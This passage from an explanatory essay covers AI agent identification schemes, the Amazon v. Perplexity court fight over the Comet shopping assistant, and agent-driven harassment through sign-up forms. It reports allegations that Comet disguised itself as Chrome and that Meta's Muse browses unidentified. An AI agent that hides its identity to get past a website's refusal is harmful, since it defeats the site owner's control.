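The law firm Pillsbury says the project concerns enterprise environments, meaning agents that work with an organisation's own software and data. An employer knows which agents it runs and can require them all to carry credentials, but the owner of a public sign-up form receives requests from strangers and cannot require anything of their employers or software makers. Pillsbury adds that NIST's work is not binding, although regulators and large buyers often follow it.

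Public websites could still benefit from the answers, particularly on cancelling keys, because Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The company whose key was stolen can remove it from its own website, but other sites may go on accepting the key until they update their saved copies.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

These proposals assume that agents will identify themselves. Amazon and Perplexity have been arguing in court since November 2025 about whether an agent has to do so when it acts for a user. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.

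According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon also alleged in its complaint that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon described the failure to disclose the assistant as computer fraud.

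On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. The judge reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even to enter accounts whose owners had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Mozilla supported Perplexity, as did EFF in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Three civil liberties organisations also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

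The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the person who accesses Amazon is the user. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

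Amazon asked a larger panel of the court's judges to review the decision (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). On 10 September the court refused, leaving the August ruling in place.

The ruling does not settle whether agents must identify themselves. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and said that Amazon could still set rules in its terms of service. Ropes & Gray note that the result might also differ if the provider's servers contact the website directly, as they do for many agents.

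Amazon has since relied on those terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on how Perplexity's assistant connects to Amazon, so the accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns that point. The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

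Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's refusal to take part. The point is fair when the app takes a share of the sale or changes how the restaurant deals with its customers. Perplexity's supporters can answer that a shopper does not need a shop's permission to bring a friend or a screen reader. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, sees no easy solution because websites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more than they need, and ordinary users could break a rule they never knew about.

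The August ruling could help targets of harassment, because if the user is the one who accesses a website through an agent, the user can less easily blame the software for what it does there. However, the judges limited their holding to the word "access" in one law, so another court could reason differently about a harassment claim. The publisher of a gardening newsletter also will not sue anyone over a false sign-up, whatever its terms of service say.

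### Who would enrol, and who would check

Meunier and Major accept that people who intend to harass somebody have a reason not to sign their agents' requests. Their draft is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents, and nothing stops an operator from dropping one address and setting up another under a new name.

Most of the public cases so far, though, involve operators who meant no harm, and such people seldom change default settings. If agent software signed requests automatically, they would probably leave signing on, just as most router owners left broadcasts blocked after the default changed. Signing is simple for a company like OpenAI, which runs its agent on its own servers. Somebody who runs OpenClaw at home would need a web address to publish a key, unless the software's makers provided one.

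A valid signature shows only that whoever controls the key signed the request, not what the operator intends. A harasser could sign every request with a new, valid key, so a website that took any valid signature as evidence of good intentions would be worse off than before. The signature becomes useful once a website has some experience with the agents behind an address, or knows that a company with a reputation to lose will answer complaints about them.

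Many small websites will not check signatures at all. A newsletter's owner would do the work, while most of the benefit would go to strangers whose addresses somebody might enter. The same mismatch slowed the adoption of BCP 38. A company such as Cloudflare can check signatures for thousands of websites, but that would not cover forgotten blogs like some of those that flooded ProPublica's reporters.

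Partial adoption does much more to help trace a flood of emails than to prevent one, provided that the agent signed its requests. If a tenth of the relays in Payer and Wüest's average wave had refused unidentified requests, about 1,760 of the 1,957 emails would still have arrived. But a few relays that kept a signature could be enough to lead the target to the right company.

### Anonymity and competition

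If every request required an identity, a person could no longer ask an agent to look up a clinic or report a crime without leaving a record. Personhood credentials would protect a frightened witness better than delegation from a named user would, but the witness would need to get a credential from an issuer first.

Meunier and Major write that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. This is only advice, because they leave the decision to each website. If large websites turned away unsigned visitors, signing would in effect become compulsory.

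Identification also makes it easier to keep competitors out. A shop can block an agent that identifies itself, either to stop abuse or to protect the shop's own AI assistant, and outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applies. Websites are also likely to admit agents from a few well-known companies before they admit a student's homemade agent. One of the emails to Bruce Schneier contained the complaint that disclosure brings an agent no better treatment. As long as that is true, even well-meaning operators have a reason to stay unidentified, and identification does less to help targets of harassment.

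Websites could change this by offering identified agents benefits such as a higher rate limit or no CAPTCHA. The draft supports this by letting a website set a separate policy for each address. A website that blocked an agent could also publish its reason, which would help others notice when the real aim was to hinder a competitor.

### Agents that look like ordinary browsers

Websites can respond to the problem of enrolment by offering risky functions only to identified agents. For example, a restaurant might let an agent book a table for twelve only if the agent shows a signature from a known company and a user's permission. An abuser who refused to enrol would lose access to the function, so the restaurant would not need to identify the abuser.

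The rule works only if the restaurant can tell an agent from a person. Comet's assistant acts through its user's browser, with the user's network address and login, and the six browser-like products in Staufer and colleagues' index are also hard to tell from a person. If people can still book a table for twelve without identifying themselves, any agent that looks like a person can too, and the rule would mainly restrict agents that disclose that they are agents.

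Such a rule covers everyone only if the website applies it to every visitor who uses the function. The website could require an account, a deposit, a confirmed address or a personhood credential before it accepts a booking. An agent could meet the requirement with its user's permission, and the website would no longer need to know whether software had filled in the form.

Asking everyone for identification burdens honest visitors more, so it makes sense only where a single false request can do real harm. A newsletter that sends one confirmation email and then stops hardly needs it. A company that sends a driver to somebody's home has more reason to ask, particularly when the customer has never ordered to that address. Tip lines and emergency numbers cannot ask for it, because they have to remain open to people who are unable or afraid to identify themselves.
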